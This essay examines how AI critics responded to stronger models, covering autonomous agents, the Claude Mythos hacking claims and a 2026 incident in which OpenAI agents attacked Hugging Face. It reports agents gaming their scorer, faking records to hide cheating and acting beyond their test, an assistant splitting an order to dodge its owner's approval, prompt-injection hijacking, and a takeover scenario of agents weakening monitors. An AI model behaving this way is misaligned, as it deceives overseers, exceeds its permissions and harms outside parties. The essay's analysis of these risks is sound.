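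"Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed" gives a historical example from 1980, when American computers reported more than 2,000 Soviet missiles heading for North America. Bomber crews ran to their stations. People then checked the report against other warning systems and found that it was false.

Each judgement comes from reading and reasoning, not measurement, and the values have no weights, so nobody can add them up. The detailed appendix also describes some safety risks of multi-step agents as "impossible to predict or prevent". That claim is too strong for the proposal, because if it were true, developers should not build the fourth level either, which Mitchell and colleagues allow.

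### Whether the argument needs capable machines

Suppose a clinic's chatbot drafts ten letters a day and gets one of them wrong. The receptionist reads every draft and catches the mistake. The clinic then buys an agent that gets only one action in a hundred wrong, and lets it take 1,000 actions a day without review. The agent makes ten mistakes a day, and nobody sees them before they take effect. A better model can therefore lead to more harm once people stop checking its work.

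Much of the case against full autonomy assumes only that models sometimes fail and that people find them useful enough to give them wide permissions. The second assumption is modest, and companies were already selling agents by the end of 2024. Someone who thinks language models understand nothing can accept both.

Hijacking requires even less. An attacker hides instructions in an email or web page, and an agent that reads them sends the attacker confidential files. Reducing ordinary errors would not remove this danger, because the agent may follow the instructions perfectly without detecting that they came from an attacker.

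One part of the argument does depend on capability. Mitchell and colleagues fear that an agent might design a process that gets around a guardrail, and a system that can barely write a working program is unlikely to do that. This danger grows as models improve, while the danger from simple mistakes shrinks, at least per action. Anna and Bilal, who disagreed about the chance of uncontrollable AI, could therefore both support the proposal, Anna because agents make mistakes and Bilal because they might get around guardrails.

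Verification is a better candidate for a crux. Mitchell and colleagues call for new methods to check that an agent stays within its limits. If those methods worked, the argument from risk would be much weaker. But they also say that people should always keep some control, even over an AGI. That sounds more like a view about who should make decisions than a forecast, and no test result would refute it.

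### Whittaker and the concert ticket

Meredith Whittaker, president of the foundation behind the encrypted messaging app Signal, has made a narrower case against agents, based on the access they need to personal data. At the South by Southwest festival in March 2025, she described an agent that finds a concert, buys tickets, adds the date to the user's calendar and tells the user's friends. Such an agent needs access to the user's browser, credit card, calendar and messages. Whittaker compared this to root permission, which lets a program do anything on a computer. She also expected the agent to send much of the data to a company's servers, because powerful models are too large to run on a phone.

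Signal encrypts a message on the sender's phone, and only the recipient's phone can decrypt it. This protects the message in transit, but an agent on either phone can read it in plain text. The message is exposed whether or not the agent understands it or books the right concert.

Engineers could reduce the problem by, for example, giving an agent a card with a $100 limit, letting it write to the calendar without reading it, or running a small model on the phone. But each restriction makes the agent less convenient, and the company is selling convenience. Better models would probably make Whittaker's worry more pressing, because more people would think the convenience was worth the risk.

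### Objections to the proposed limit

Mitchell and colleagues report supporters' arguments that complete agents would help scientists understand human intelligence, that strong AI could make up for human error, and that AGI could help with hunger and climate change. They answer that AGI, if anyone builds it, should not be fully autonomous. They also conclude that full autonomy has "no clear benefit", which is hard to reconcile with their appendix, where they list the complete automation of complex processes and possible breakthroughs on climate among its benefits. They would do better to argue that a system that asks permission at important moments could provide most of these benefits. That is plausible for climate research, where an hour's delay does little harm, but less convincing for defending a network against an attack that takes seconds.

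Writing code may also be the wrong place to draw the line. An agent that writes programs inside a sealed test environment can do little harm, while one that only chooses among fixed tools can do a lot if one of the tools moves money. The purchasing assistant that split a $900 glove order to avoid its owner's approval had written no code. Developers also often give a multi-step agent a tool that runs any command the agent types. A person has then chosen which functions exist, but one of them can do almost anything, so the top two levels no longer differ.

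The difference matters for coding agents, which write a program, run it, read the error and try again. By the table's description, this puts them at the top of the scale. By the definition that mentions "predefined constraints", they are not fully autonomous as long as they stay inside the environment their developers set up. The second reading is easier to defend. Under it, companies should not build agents that can leave that environment, which is also what AI safety researchers mean by containment.

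It is also unclear how much protection human control provides. The officers in 1980 could check other warning systems, but a clinic manager who approves 200 requests a day sees only the agent's own description of each one, and after a week she may approve them all without reading them. Mitchell and colleagues could reply that this is a reason to design better oversight, with fewer requests and independent information. But a law that only required a human to click "approve" would meet the literal terms of their proposal while doing little for safety.

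### Four responses to stronger models

Mitchell's position has moved, though perhaps less than the proposal suggests. In 2023 TIME's *Margaret Mitchell* placed her in a camp which held that AI was less powerful than many people claimed, and that talk of the end of the world helped the companies selling it. She is still scornful of AGI, which she has called "just vibes and snake oil", according to OODA Loop's *Margaret Mitchell*. But the agents paper treats current systems as able to plan for situations their developers did not describe, and it puts loss of human control among the worst dangers. She seems to rank that danger higher now because companies began to sell language models as agents that act with little human input, a reason that does not require believing a superintelligence is coming.

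Other critics have responded to better models in at least four ways.

Bender and Hanna deny that the gains matter. Their 2025 book *The AI Con* calls artificial intelligence a con run for someone's profit, and predicts that it will make people's jobs worse rather than replace them. Bender still thinks that when a model seems to reason, people are reading the reasoning into its text. She approves of some machine learning, such as spell-checkers, as long as the task is well defined. The prediction about jobs is the weak point, because whether software replaces a translator depends on how well it translates, or how well her employer thinks it does, and Bender's argument about meaning can't settle either.

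Eryk Salvaggio, who read the parrot passage sentence by sentence, still holds to the critique while accepting that language models have improved. In *Stochastic Flocks and the Critical Problem of 'Useful' AI*, Salvaggio (2026) writes that they now handle complex tasks more efficiently and can rewrite code until it works. He calls a group of interacting agents a "stochastic flock" and thinks it makes the old problems worse. He also describes a new problem, "slopware", which is software that people generate faster than anyone can review it. His example is a household finance calculator with a fixed value that suits the single man who made it but causes overdraft fees when a single mother uses it.

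The example is convincing because the program does what its maker wanted. A better model would fix the problem only if someone asked about other households. Salvaggio's claim that hallucinations are mathematically impossible to eliminate is less convincing. Even if that is right, it doesn't determine how rare they can become, and hospitals already rely on people who sometimes make mistakes.

Salvaggio says critics who complain that AI doesn't even work are avoiding the real issue, since a system that didn't work would threaten nobody's job. Bender wrote that she had struggled to get past his first sentence, "AI technology is advancing", and asked what he meant by "AI" and how he had measured the advance. In his reply on Cybernetic Forests, Salvaggio said he meant language models that write code, and that the advance was in marketing and user experience. That is a smaller claim than he made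 in February, when he told readers to expect "true advances in the models". He also said that expert criticism had never depended on the models being useless.

This is true of only some criticism. An artist whose work a company took without permission has the same complaint whether the resulting model is good or bad. But Gebru's doubts about the need for data centres, and Bender's about synthetic text in hospitals, depend on how useful the models are.

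In *Contra Literacy-Laundering* (July 2026), Ishani Ray and the cognitive scientist Olivia Guest rejected the choice between dismissing AI and adjusting to it. They say the issue is "what kind of working is happening and at whose cost". They are concerned with what people lose when statistical pattern-matching replaces thinking, how schools teach "AI literacy", and the displacement of work that mostly women do. In *Against the Uncritical Adoption of 'AI' Technologies in Academia*, Guest, Suarez and colleagues compared universities' acceptance of AI companies' rhetoric to their earlier acceptance of the tobacco and oil industries' rhetoric.

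Student essays are a good test of this approach. A student whose chatbot writes a bad essay gets a poor mark and may learn to do the work, but one whose chatbot writes a good essay gets a good mark and learns nothing. On this view, a more capable model can do more harm even though it passes every test of quality. The argument is harder to apply to work done only for its result, such as reconciling a clinic's invoices. Missing a chance to think doesn't matter there, although the person doing the work may mind losing the job.

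The fourth response is to object to the goal of building AGI. In *The TESCREAL Bundle* (2024), Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres trace the pursuit of AGI to overlapping ideologies, including transhumanism and longtermism, that they connect to the eugenics movement. They also make an engineering argument that doesn't depend on this history. Engineers normally state what a product is for and what conditions it must withstand, then test it under those conditions. Nobody can do this for a system that is supposed to do anything anywhere, so Gebru and Torres call such systems unsafe by design and want developers to build narrow ones.

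A transcription program for court hearings is an example of what Gebru and Torres have in mind. Testers can list the languages, accents and levels of background noise it must handle, and then count its errors. But a court could also test a general model for the same job. Gebru and Torres would be right to answer that this tests one use, while the company sells the model for thousands of others. Their objection is therefore stronger against selling an untested system for every purpose than against building a general one. Better performance doesn't weaken the objection, because testers have more to check when a system can do more.

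In 2025, Borhane Blili-Hamelin and colleagues published a closely related proposal to give up AGI as a research goal. In her encyclopedia article, Bender draws on their work to distinguish three meanings of "general". It can mean that a system works on data its developers held back from training. It can also mean that one type of algorithm suits many tasks, with a separate system for each, or that a machine learns as flexibly as a person. She finds the last meaning most troubling, because if machines learn from data and must learn everything people do, researchers will try to turn all of human experience into data. She links this ambition to the exploitation of data workers and to programs that supposedly detect criminals from their faces.

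The table compares each person's recent position with what he or she had argued before.

| Person | What changed | In what way |
|---|---|---|
| Margaret Mitchell | Both, the first only a little | Takes agents' planning seriously, and adds loss of human control |
| Bender and Hanna | Neither | Apply the same account of language models to newer systems |
| Salvaggio | Both | Grants that the models do useful work, and adds slopware and errors that are hard to trace |
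| Ray and Guest | Mainly the list of harms | Do not treat better models as a reason to revise the critique, and stress lost thinking and women's work |
| Gebru | The list of harms | Adds systems too general to test, and the ideology behind them |
| Torres | The list of harms | Once wrote on existential risk, and now counts longtermism itself as a danger |
| Blili-Hamelin | Neither | Moved from analysing disputes about AGI to proposing that the field drop it |
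| Whittaker | The list of harms | Extends a long-standing criticism of surveillance to agents on personal devices |

### The complaint that critics fell silent

Some observers think the critics' view of AI capabilities is out of date. Soon after GPT-4 appeared, the newsletter The Algorithmic Bridge asked why "AI ethics people" had gone quiet. It argued that they had tied good arguments about transparency and responsibility to a bad one, that the technology wasn't much good, and that people who used GPT-4 and liked it then rejected all of these arguments. Bowman had given a similar warning about credibility in 2021.

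The claimed silence is doubtful. The newsletter's writer admitted that they might just be in a different echo chamber, and *The AI Con*, the agents paper and other work have appeared since. The point about credibility is harder to dismiss. When Bender compares a chatbot to a Magic 8 Ball, people who have used one to fix a spreadsheet have little reason to listen to what she says next about the workers who labelled its data.

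In February 2026, Dan Kagan-Kans made a political version of the complaint in Transformer's *The left is missing out on AI*. He argued that left-wing writers had adopted Bender's account of language models and wrongly treated the question of what AI can do as settled. He collected passages from The Nation, The New Republic, The New York Review of Books and n+1, all describing models as machines that predict or rearrange words. In autumn 2025, weeks before the release of Gemini 3, GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.5, n+1 had also claimed that AI's improvement was already slowing and forecast that it would stall.

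Kagan-Kans also reports a possible cause. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who directs an AI research programme at Cambridge, told him that the researchers most optimistic about rapid progress had disproportionately gone to industry, partly because their work needed so much computing power. That would leave universities more sceptical than the field as a whole, so people who trust academics more than companies would hear mostly from sceptics. By the same reasoning, people who listen mainly to companies hear mostly from optimists. Transformer accepts this and says industry has probably become too optimistic.

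His evidence is a handful of magazine passages, a podcaster's joke and some popular posts, which can't show what most people on the left believe. He also lists politicians, including Bernie Sanders, who take AI very seriously. It can be true both that bosses want to replace workers with AI and that the AI can't do the work, though he finds this contradictory. A manager can fire a translator and install software that translates badly, so she still loses her job and the customers get worse translations.

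The replies differed in how much they conceded. The technology journalist Brian Merchant disputed the premise in *Actually, the left is winning the AI debate*. A writer for Aftermath, who identifies as a "hard leftist and gadget lover", objected to the idea that attitudes to technology follow political lines. But Bracy, in *The Critics are Right*, mostly sided with Kagan-Kans and warned that progressives were making themselves irrelevant to a public that now sees AI as revolutionary. Under the original essay, a historian commented that colleagues in the humanities worry less about whether the models work than about students using them before learning basic skills.

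Kagan-Kans assumes that what people believe about AI's capabilities determines what they do. If AI is fake, he writes, all that remains is to dispel the myth, and perhaps even that is unnecessary because the bubble will burst by itself. This describes the n+1 forecast well, and Salvaggio makes much the same point when he calls waiting for a failing industry to collapse a form of passivity. Bender is an exception, because she denies that the models understand anything and still campaigns to keep them out of schools, hospitals and courts.

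It fits Margaret Mitchell even less well. Kagan-Kans names her only as a co-author of the Stochastic Parrots paper, but a year before his essay appeared, she and her colleagues at Hugging Face took agents seriously enough to ask developers not to build the most autonomous ones.

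## Claude Mythos Preview and the charge of hype

On 7 April 2026, two months after Kagan-Kans's essay, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview. The company said it would not yet release the model to the public because the model was dangerously good at breaking into software. Critics called the announcement an advertisement. Unlike most claims about AGI, Anthropic's claim about the model's hacking ability was specific enough for outsiders to test, and some soon did.

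### What Anthropic claimed in April

To break into a program, an attacker has to find a vulnerability, which is a mistake in the code that could let someone in, and then develop an exploit, which is a working method of using that mistake. In *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities*, Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026) claimed on Anthropic's behalf that the model was far ahead of its predecessors at both.

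Anthropic reported that Mythos Preview had found and exploited previously unknown vulnerabilities in every major operating system and web browser when a user asked it to. The oldest was a 27-year-old vulnerability in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. Anthropic believed the model had found thousands of other serious vulnerabilities. Anthropic engineers with no security training could ask it for an attack in the evening and have a working one by morning.

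The clearest comparison used vulnerabilities in the Firefox browser that its makers had since fixed. Claude Opus 4.6 had turned them into working exploits only twice in several hundred attempts. When Anthropic repeated the experiment with Mythos Preview, it got 181 working exploits. Carlini and colleagues said that nobody had trained the model specifically to write exploits, and that the skill came from general improvements in coding, reasoning and autonomy. If that is right, other companies' models will acquire it too.

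Anthropic therefore gave the model only to selected companies and open-source developers, through a programme called Project Glasswing, so they could fix important software before similar models became common. Quartz (2026) reported that the company committed up to $100 million in usage credits. Anthropic expected such models to help defenders more than attackers in the long run, but feared that attackers might have the advantage at first. Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring LLMs’ ability to develop exploits*, later explained that the model's ability to develop exploits and combine them into complete attacks had worried them most.

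Outsiders could check very little of this in April. More than 99% of the vulnerabilities were still unfixed, and publishing the details would have helped attackers. Anthropic admitted that some of its claims were hard to verify. It published digital fingerprints of some of the secret reports and promised to release each report within 135 days of notifying the software's developers. A fingerprint can prove that nobody has altered a report since April, but not that the vulnerability in it is serious. To check the model's severity ratings, Anthropic hired security professionals to review 198 reports by hand. They gave exactly the same rating as the model in 89% of cases. However, Anthropic chose and paid the reviewers, and they checked only a small part of the several thousand reports.

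### The advertising argument

Bender told the BBC that such warnings were "part of this pattern of unsubstantiated claims of power", according to Tech Policy Lab's *AI companies distracting with fear-mongering, Faculty Associate says* (2026). She said the companies were pointing to an imagined machine that destroys humanity to distract from the environmental destruction and labour exploitation they were responsible for.

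Some security specialists were also dismissive. In The Tech Report's *Claude Mythos Is Mostly “Marketing Hype”*, security researcher Bruce Schneier said many smaller models were just as capable. Daniel Stenberg, lead developer of curl, which a huge number of devices use to transfer data, called the hype "primarily marketing".

Quanta Magazine's *Why Do We Tell Ourselves Scary Stories About AI?* (2026) explains why a company might want its product to sound frightening. AI companies publish "system cards" that describe a model's training and failures. These resemble the side-effect lists in drug advertisements, but the companies volunteer them. Frightened readers repeat the stories in them and marvel at the technology. One story in GPT-4's card left out the prompts and other help that people had given the model.

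Written out, the argument has three premises:

1. Anthropic gains if customers and investors think its model is extraordinarily powerful, and a frightening warning encourages them to think so.
2. A company that gains from a claim is likely to exaggerate it.
3. Outsiders could not check the claim, because Anthropic controlled the model and most of the evidence.

Supporters dispute the first premise. *How scary is Claude Mythos?* (2026), by 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation close to effective altruism, says that Anthropic was losing billions in revenue by not releasing the model. A warning is more believable when it costs the company money. But the loss may have been brief, since the programmer Willison (2026) notes that Anthropic released two newer models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, on 9 June. A company might also accept lower sales for a few months to build a reputation that later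 brings in more customers.

The third premise was largely true in April, and it is the best part of the argument. In *Mythos and Cybersecurity*, Schneier (2026) called for independent audits, mandatory disclosure of overall performance figures, and funded access for academics and civil-society researchers.

The premises support a weaker conclusion than some critics drew. Suppose a reader thought, before the announcement, that there was a 30% chance of a model like this appearing in 2026. If Anthropic would have made the same announcement whether or not it had such a model, the announcement is not evidence either way, and the reader should still think 30%. The company's motive is a reason to disregard its word, but not to go below 30%. To learn more, the reader needs evidence from someone else.

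*Against credulous AI hype*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, makes a similar argument. It recommends treating model releases as advertising, but adds that this "does not mean that everything reported is false". The post criticises the 80,000 Hours account, so people close to AI safety also complained about hype. Ingram, in *Anthropic's new Mythos model*, compares the company to a boy who cries wolf while selling shares in Wolf Inc., but notes that the wolf does come in the fable.

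Bender's point about distraction is separate, because a true warning can also draw attention away from exploited workers. But her description fits talk of extinction better than it fits this announcement, which was mostly about people using AI to break into computers. Computer break-ins already happen, and IAPS's *Mythos and the Evolving Cyber Landscape* gives the example of WannaCry, a 2017 attack that relied on a software vulnerability and forced British hospitals to cancel thousands of appointments. Someone who cares mainly about present harms has good reason to ask whether such attacks are becoming easier.

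### Three successes in ten attempts

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) ran its own tests, starting with puzzles in which a model has to break into a small system and retrieve a hidden piece of text. According to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, Mythos Preview succeeded on 73% of the expert-level puzzles, which no model could complete before April 2025.

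Each puzzle tests a narrow skill, whereas a real attack requires many steps in sequence. AISI had therefore built The Last Ones, a simulated 32-step attack on a company's network that it estimates would take a person 20 hours. Mythos Preview was the first model to complete it, in 3 of 10 attempts. It completed an average of 22 steps, compared with 16 for Opus 4.6, the next best model. It failed to complete a second simulation, Cooling Tower, which involves industrial equipment. But it got stuck on the ordinary computers in that network, so the failure is weak evidence about its skill with the industrial equipment.

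In May, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* gave results for a newer version of Mythos Preview. It completed The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts and Cooling Tower in 3 of 10. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 completed The Last Ones in 3 of 10. With only ten attempts, three successes are compatible with a true success rate anywhere from about 7% to 65%, so the newer version's rise from three to six on The Last Ones might be luck. The first completion of Cooling Tower is better evidence that the newer version had improved.

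AISI acknowledged the limits of these tests. Its researchers told the model to attack and started it inside the network. The network had no defenders or defensive software, and the model was not penalized for actions that would have set off an alarm. AISI concluded that Mythos Preview could attack "small, weakly defended and vulnerable" company systems by itself, but could not say for sure whether it would succeed against well-defended ones. The results could also understate the danger, because the model was still making progress when it reached AISI's limit on computation.

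### Whether the model was ahead of the trend

The day after the announcement, Marcus objected in *Three reasons to think that the Claude Mythos announcement from Anthropic was overblown* that Anthropic had made the test easier than real life by turning off sandboxing, the protection that stops a program from reaching the rest of a computer. He also wrote that openly released models could already do a fair amount of what Mythos Preview did, and that the model was only incrementally better than other recent ones.

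The sandboxing objection is a good reason not to count the Firefox figures as successful attacks on real users. It doesn't apply to everything Anthropic reported, because Carlini and colleagues also described a browser attack that escaped the sandbox. The claim about open models seems to rest on work like that of AISLE, a security start-up that found some small open models could recognise several of Anthropic's showcase vulnerabilities. Recognising a mistake in a passage of code that someone has picked out is much easier than finding it in a whole program. AISLE also sells products, so the advertising argument applies to it too.

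Other people agreed that the improvement was incremental. Newport, in *Is Claude Mythos “Terrifying” or Just Hype?*, noted that the model scored 83.1% on a well-known security benchmark, against 66.6% for Opus 4.6, and called this solid progress rather than a nightmarish leap. The failure rate also fell by about half, from 33.4% to 16.9%. Ramez Naam, who also disputes METR's time horizons, compared the model with rivals on a broad index of benchmarks. According to Zvi, in *Claude Mythos #3*, Naam found that it broke Anthropic's own trend but not the industry's, because Anthropic's earlier models had been well behind OpenAI's. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, doubted that the analysis meant much. *The AI Security Landscape*, from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body to which Anthropic belongs, calls the performance extraordinary but denies that it reflects a sudden jump in capability.

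The most thorough comparison came in June from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress. *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) combines about fifteen security benchmarks, most of which measure skill at exploits, into one index. It puts the April version of Mythos Preview about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90% confidence interval of 3 to 13 months, and GPT-5.5 about three months ahead. People who saw no difference between the two models had often used scores from an earlier, weaker version of Mythos Preview, or benchmarks on which both models were close to the maximum. The index isn't fully independent of the AI companies, because they supplied several of the scores, and one of the tests with the biggest gains was Anthropic's own.

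Marcus and Epoch can both be right, because a model may be close to the trend across all subjects and well ahead of it in one. When a new exploit benchmark caused excitement in May, Marcus (2026) replied that it covered a single domain and not general-purpose AI. That matters for forecasting AGI, but it doesn't reduce the risk that exploits pose to a hospital with outdated software.

### What defenders found

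There was no good benchmark for finding unknown vulnerabilities, so Epoch looked at what Anthropic's partners reported. Mozilla, which makes Firefox, considered the model as good as elite security researchers, though the model found no entirely new kind of vulnerability. Palo Alto Networks, a security company, said Mythos Preview and other leading models had done a year's worth of testing in under three weeks. Cloudflare, which runs a large part of the internet's infrastructure, said the model could combine several minor flaws into a serious attack.

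Public records also show that serious vulnerabilities recorded by 21 notable organisations were 142% above their 2025 level in April and 262% above it in May. But the partners were suddenly spending far more on the search, and an older model with the same budget might have found many of the same vulnerabilities. Epoch concluded that Mythos Preview and earlier models were all very good at finding vulnerabilities, and that the new model's advantage may be that it raises fewer false alarms.

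Curl was a harder test because people had already searched its code with several AI tools. *Mythos finds a curl vulnerability* (Stenberg, 2026) reports that the model found one vulnerability, of low severity. Epoch also counts four false alarms. Stenberg saw no evidence that the model found problems "to any particular higher or more advanced degree" than earlier tools. He had not used the model himself. In a passage reproduced on Bubbles, a link-sharing site, he says that Anthropic promised him access and then offered to have someone else run it.

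Stenberg's November report, *curl on OSS-Scanner*, is more detailed. It describes a scanning service from Anthropic that sent curl's developers 45 supposed vulnerabilities at once. Anthropic doesn't officially say which model the service uses.

| The developers' verdict | Reports |
|---|---|
| Real vulnerability, all of low severity | 5 |
| Ordinary bug | 36 |
| Not a bug | 3 |
| Completely wrong | 1 |

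The wrong report recommended a change that would have introduced the vulnerability it warned about. Still, 41 of the 45 reports identified something worth fixing. Stenberg judged the reports high in quality but said they called bugs vulnerabilities far too readily, though he acknowledged that curl had recently raised its own standard for using the word. The five real vulnerabilities also complicate his conclusion from May. Unless curl's developers introduced all five since then, the code still contained at least one in the spring that Mythos Preview missed.

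The 11% that curl confirmed and the 89% agreement Anthropic reported in April measure different things. Anthropic's contractors were checking severity ratings in a selection of reports, while curl's developers were deciding whether minor problems counted as vulnerabilities at all. The developers' verdict still deserves some weight in estimating how many of Anthropic's "thousands" are serious, because they have to maintain the software.

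### Which claims held up, and who moved

| Anthropic's claim | Evidence from outside the company | Result |
|---|---|---|
| A leap in developing exploits | AISI's simulations and Epoch's index | Largely confirmed, but not against active defenders |
| A leap in finding vulnerabilities | Partners' reports, public records and curl | Great skill confirmed, size of the advance unclear |
| Thousands of serious vulnerabilities | A surge in public records, but no full outside check | Plausible, exact number unconfirmed |

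Marcus shifted his position slightly after AISI's first results. He wrote in *Claude Mythos, evaluated* that the model "really does arm attackers to a greater degree" than its predecessors, although he still thought the media had somewhat oversold it. In September, t3n (2026) reported that Bender and Gebru were still warning of breathless hype, with Anthropic's claim about Mythos as an example. On the other side, Cheng and colleagues put more emphasis in May on exploits, where the outside evidence is strongest, but did not withdraw the claim about finding vulnerabilities.

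The evidence changed people's descriptions of the model more than their recommendations. Marcus wanted better regulation and computer security when he thought the announcement was overblown, and he wanted them just as much after AISI's tests. Schneier's proposal for mandatory disclosure would make sense whether Mythos Preview was a breakthrough or an ordinary product with a clever launch, because without it the public would have to rely on Anthropic's word.

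## The attack on Hugging Face and how each side read it

The tests of Mythos Preview measured how well a model could attack a company when researchers told it to. In July 2026 a group of OpenAI's agents attacked a real company, Hugging Face, without being told to. Margaret Mitchell and three colleagues were at Hugging Face when they wrote their proposal against fully autonomous agents.

OpenAI was evaluating the agents on a set of hacking problems. It had meant to keep them apart, but about 1,200 of them exchanged some 70,000 messages on an improvised message board, and about 700 joined the attack, according to Forlini's *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (2026). In its technical report, OpenAI attributed most of the attack to an internal prototype "not intended for release".

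Two METR employees and a researcher from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, spent a total of six days at OpenAI and published their findings in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026). Contrary to what many people had assumed, the agents were not after the answers to the test. They had found a way to produce answers within hours, as Greenblatt (2026) explains in a summary of the report. Their written reasoning showed that they expected the automatic scorer to reject answers obtained by cheating, although it had no such check. The most common reason they gave for joining the attack was to learn how the scorer worked so that they could trick it.

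The agents also tried to disguise their cheating. More than 7% of the transcripts contained false records that an agent had created on purpose, though the ones the investigators found were easy to notice. The agents rarely seemed to be trying to deceive people. Whether this was "scheming" in Summerfield and colleagues' sense depends on whether the term covers hiding something from a marking program.

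### The charge of denial

OpenAI accepted responsibility on 21 July. In Platformer's *A big week for AI denialism*, the journalist Casey Newton, whose fiancé works at Anthropic, describes the hostile replies he received on the social network Bluesky when he treated the news as alarming. He answers three of the arguments people sent him.

One claim was that the attack was a marketing stunt. Newton calls this ridiculous, because OpenAI lost control of its models and did not notice for days. The timeline that came out later supports him. Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on 16 July, and the next day OpenAI contacted the company as a worried customer, asking whether the attackers had reached its data. OpenAI found evidence of its own agents' involvement only on 20 July. If it had staged the attack, it is unlikely to have let Hugging Face discover it first. The weaker claim, that OpenAI could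 benefit afterwards from describing a security failure as proof of its models' power, is harder to rule out, though Newton doubts that the benefit would be worth the damage.

Others told Newton that software has no intentions, so there was nothing to worry about. He replies that a company can be responsible for its models and still not fully control them. He also heard that the agents were only imitating stories about hackers in their training data. He accepts that this may be part of the explanation, but argues that the source of the behavior matters little to a company whose data is being stolen.

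These are good replies to weak opponents, mostly pseudonymous Bluesky users. Newton's comparison with climate denial is less fair. Many independent groups have measured the climate for decades, whereas almost everything the public knows about the attack comes from the two companies involved and from investigators OpenAI gave access to.

In September, The Nation's *Time Has Run Out for AI Risk Deniers* made the charge against better-known critics, including Bender and Gebru. When someone asked Gebru to debunk a popular account of the attack, she replied that she had not spent decades in research "to talk about the Cookie Monster not being real".

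By then, Anthropic had disclosed that its agents had hacked four companies, Meta had disclosed one case, and OpenAI had admitted to others, some of them only after outsiders found them. The Nation argues that if all this was marketing, it was failing, since the share of American adults more concerned than excited about AI rose from 37% in 2021 to 52% in 2026. That poll is weak evidence against the advertising argument, which is mainly about investors, who had kept investing, as the magazine itself points out.

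A columnist for The Star had considered articles about AI as an existential threat premature at best and scaremongering at worst, and had given priority to unemployment and data centres. The columnist decided to cover the threat in *When AI goes rogue* (2026) after several incidents that would not have been possible six months earlier. New evidence about AI capabilities had also changed Bengio's priorities in 2023.

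### "More than 50% of the way"

The physicist Max Tegmark, who leads the Future of Life Institute, told Democracy Now! that the agents were a "canary in the coal mine". Ajeya Cotra, one of the three investigators, went much further, writing that, compared with the cheating known six months earlier, the attack felt "more than 50% of the way to full-blown AI takeover". She was not sure the next warning would be as clear.

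Cotra was comparing how serious different incidents were, not estimating a 50% chance of a takeover. In earlier public cases, single agents had changed a test or read an answer file. In this attack, hundreds cooperated for days on a shared project, and some gave up their own chance of passing to get information for the others. She thought one more jump of that size might lead agents to try to keep a hidden operation running inside an AI company.

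In Cotra's account, a takeover would start there. The hidden agents would weaken the systems meant to catch them and recruit newer models, while the company handed more and more of its work to AI and governments came to depend on the results. She expected agents to be capable of the first step within about six months, or by the end of February 2027.

The attack is evidence about only some parts of this story. It showed that agents could cooperate and persist, but they made little effort to hide from people, and OpenAI managed to shut them down once it knew what they had done. There is also no agreed scale for measuring progress towards a takeover, so another investigator could read the same transcripts and say the agents got 5% of the way rather than half.

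Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute and a former safety engineer at OpenAI, objected to Cotra's statement in PBS's *What Really Happened When OpenAI Bots Escaped a Cybersecurity Test?* (2026). She said the investigators had seen messages and written reasoning but no system logs, and should have concluded that the evidence was insufficient. Her point matters most for judging the agents' motives, because a model's written reasoning may not reflect what caused its behaviour. It matters less for the finding that about 700 agents took part. The 50% figure was also Cotra's own opinion, not a finding of the report.

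### A weapon or a creature

Writers on the other side thought the problem was how people told the story. An essay in The Contrarian calls superintelligent AI the ultimate "accountability sink", the writer Dan Davies's term for something that absorbs blame so that no person has to take it. According to the essay, OpenAI could have said "look at this weapon we made and the crime we did with it", but instead it presented the AI as a mysterious creature that it had discovered and now needed resources to control.

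The essay does not deny that the attack was a strong demonstration of a dangerous technology. Its author thinks language models lack intention and understanding, but is more interested in who chose to use the technology as a weapon. The Bluesky users, by contrast, saw nothing to worry about, so Newton's word "denialism" describes only some of the sceptics.

Prospect criticises journalists' choice of experts. In September Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher, resigned from Anthropic, warning that AI could kill everyone by the end of the decade. A former colleague put the chance at more than 10% within ten years. Much of the press took them at their word because they had helped to build the technology. Bender told the magazine that critics were either ignored or placed in a "sceptics box", and that countering the companies' power requires many kinds of expertise.

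She is right that building a model does not qualify someone to estimate the chance of human extinction. But nobody has to trust an expert to accept that the attack happened, and people who build agents probably know more than most about how surprising it was.

Khlaaf gives the most detailed version of the sceptical reading. She says OpenAI trained models to break into systems, gave them an impossible task and the tools for an attack, put them in a poorly secured environment without monitoring them, and then acted surprised. She adds that a security researcher who let a harmful program loose on the internet this way would be in serious trouble.

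Eoin Higgins went further three months after the attack. *Hugging Face and the pitfalls of AI narratives* (Higgins, 2026) argues that the agents were not really "hacking" because nobody had restricted them properly and they followed a logical path to an outside server. This is unconvincing because entering a server without permission is still hacking, even if the route was logical and poorly guarded. Khlaaf's version is stronger because she accepts that the agents attacked Hugging Face and disputes only who was to blame.

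### Gebru on faulty systems

Timnit Gebru said on 1 October, in Democracy Now!'s *The Real Existential Risk Is AI CEOs Avoiding Oversight* (2026), that technology leaders should be discussing "faulty, unreliable systems" but were marketing them as all-knowing and superintelligent. She accused them of lobbying for "self-policing" to avoid liability under existing laws. Goodman (2026), in *The Real Existential Risk Is AI Company CEOs*, quotes her calling this "a ploy for regulatory capture", meaning that an industry gains control of the rules meant to restrain it.

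The word "faulty" is useful because people know what to do about faulty products, and a court can hear a case about one without a theory of machine minds. But the word describes both a car that won't start and a car that accelerates when the driver brakes. The agents were faulty in the second way. They did things their makers did not want and did them quite well, and greater capability makes that kind of fault worse.

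Gebru's demand that companies answer for their products under existing law would make sense however capable the agents were, but her dismissal of existential risk depends much more on what AI can do. She told Duran in a November interview that she kept having to tell journalists that "magical machine gods don't exist". Few of the people alarmed by the attack had claimed that such a machine already existed. Cotra's argument was about what ordinary agents might do after another jump in scale and persistence.

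Gebru also told Duran that OpenAI and Anthropic had been amplifying their warnings ahead of selling shares to the public and to win defence contracts. She then said they were using the warnings as an excuse not to sell shares. Both might be true at different times, but if the same motive can explain both selling shares and cancelling the sale, watching what the companies do cannot show whether they have that motive.

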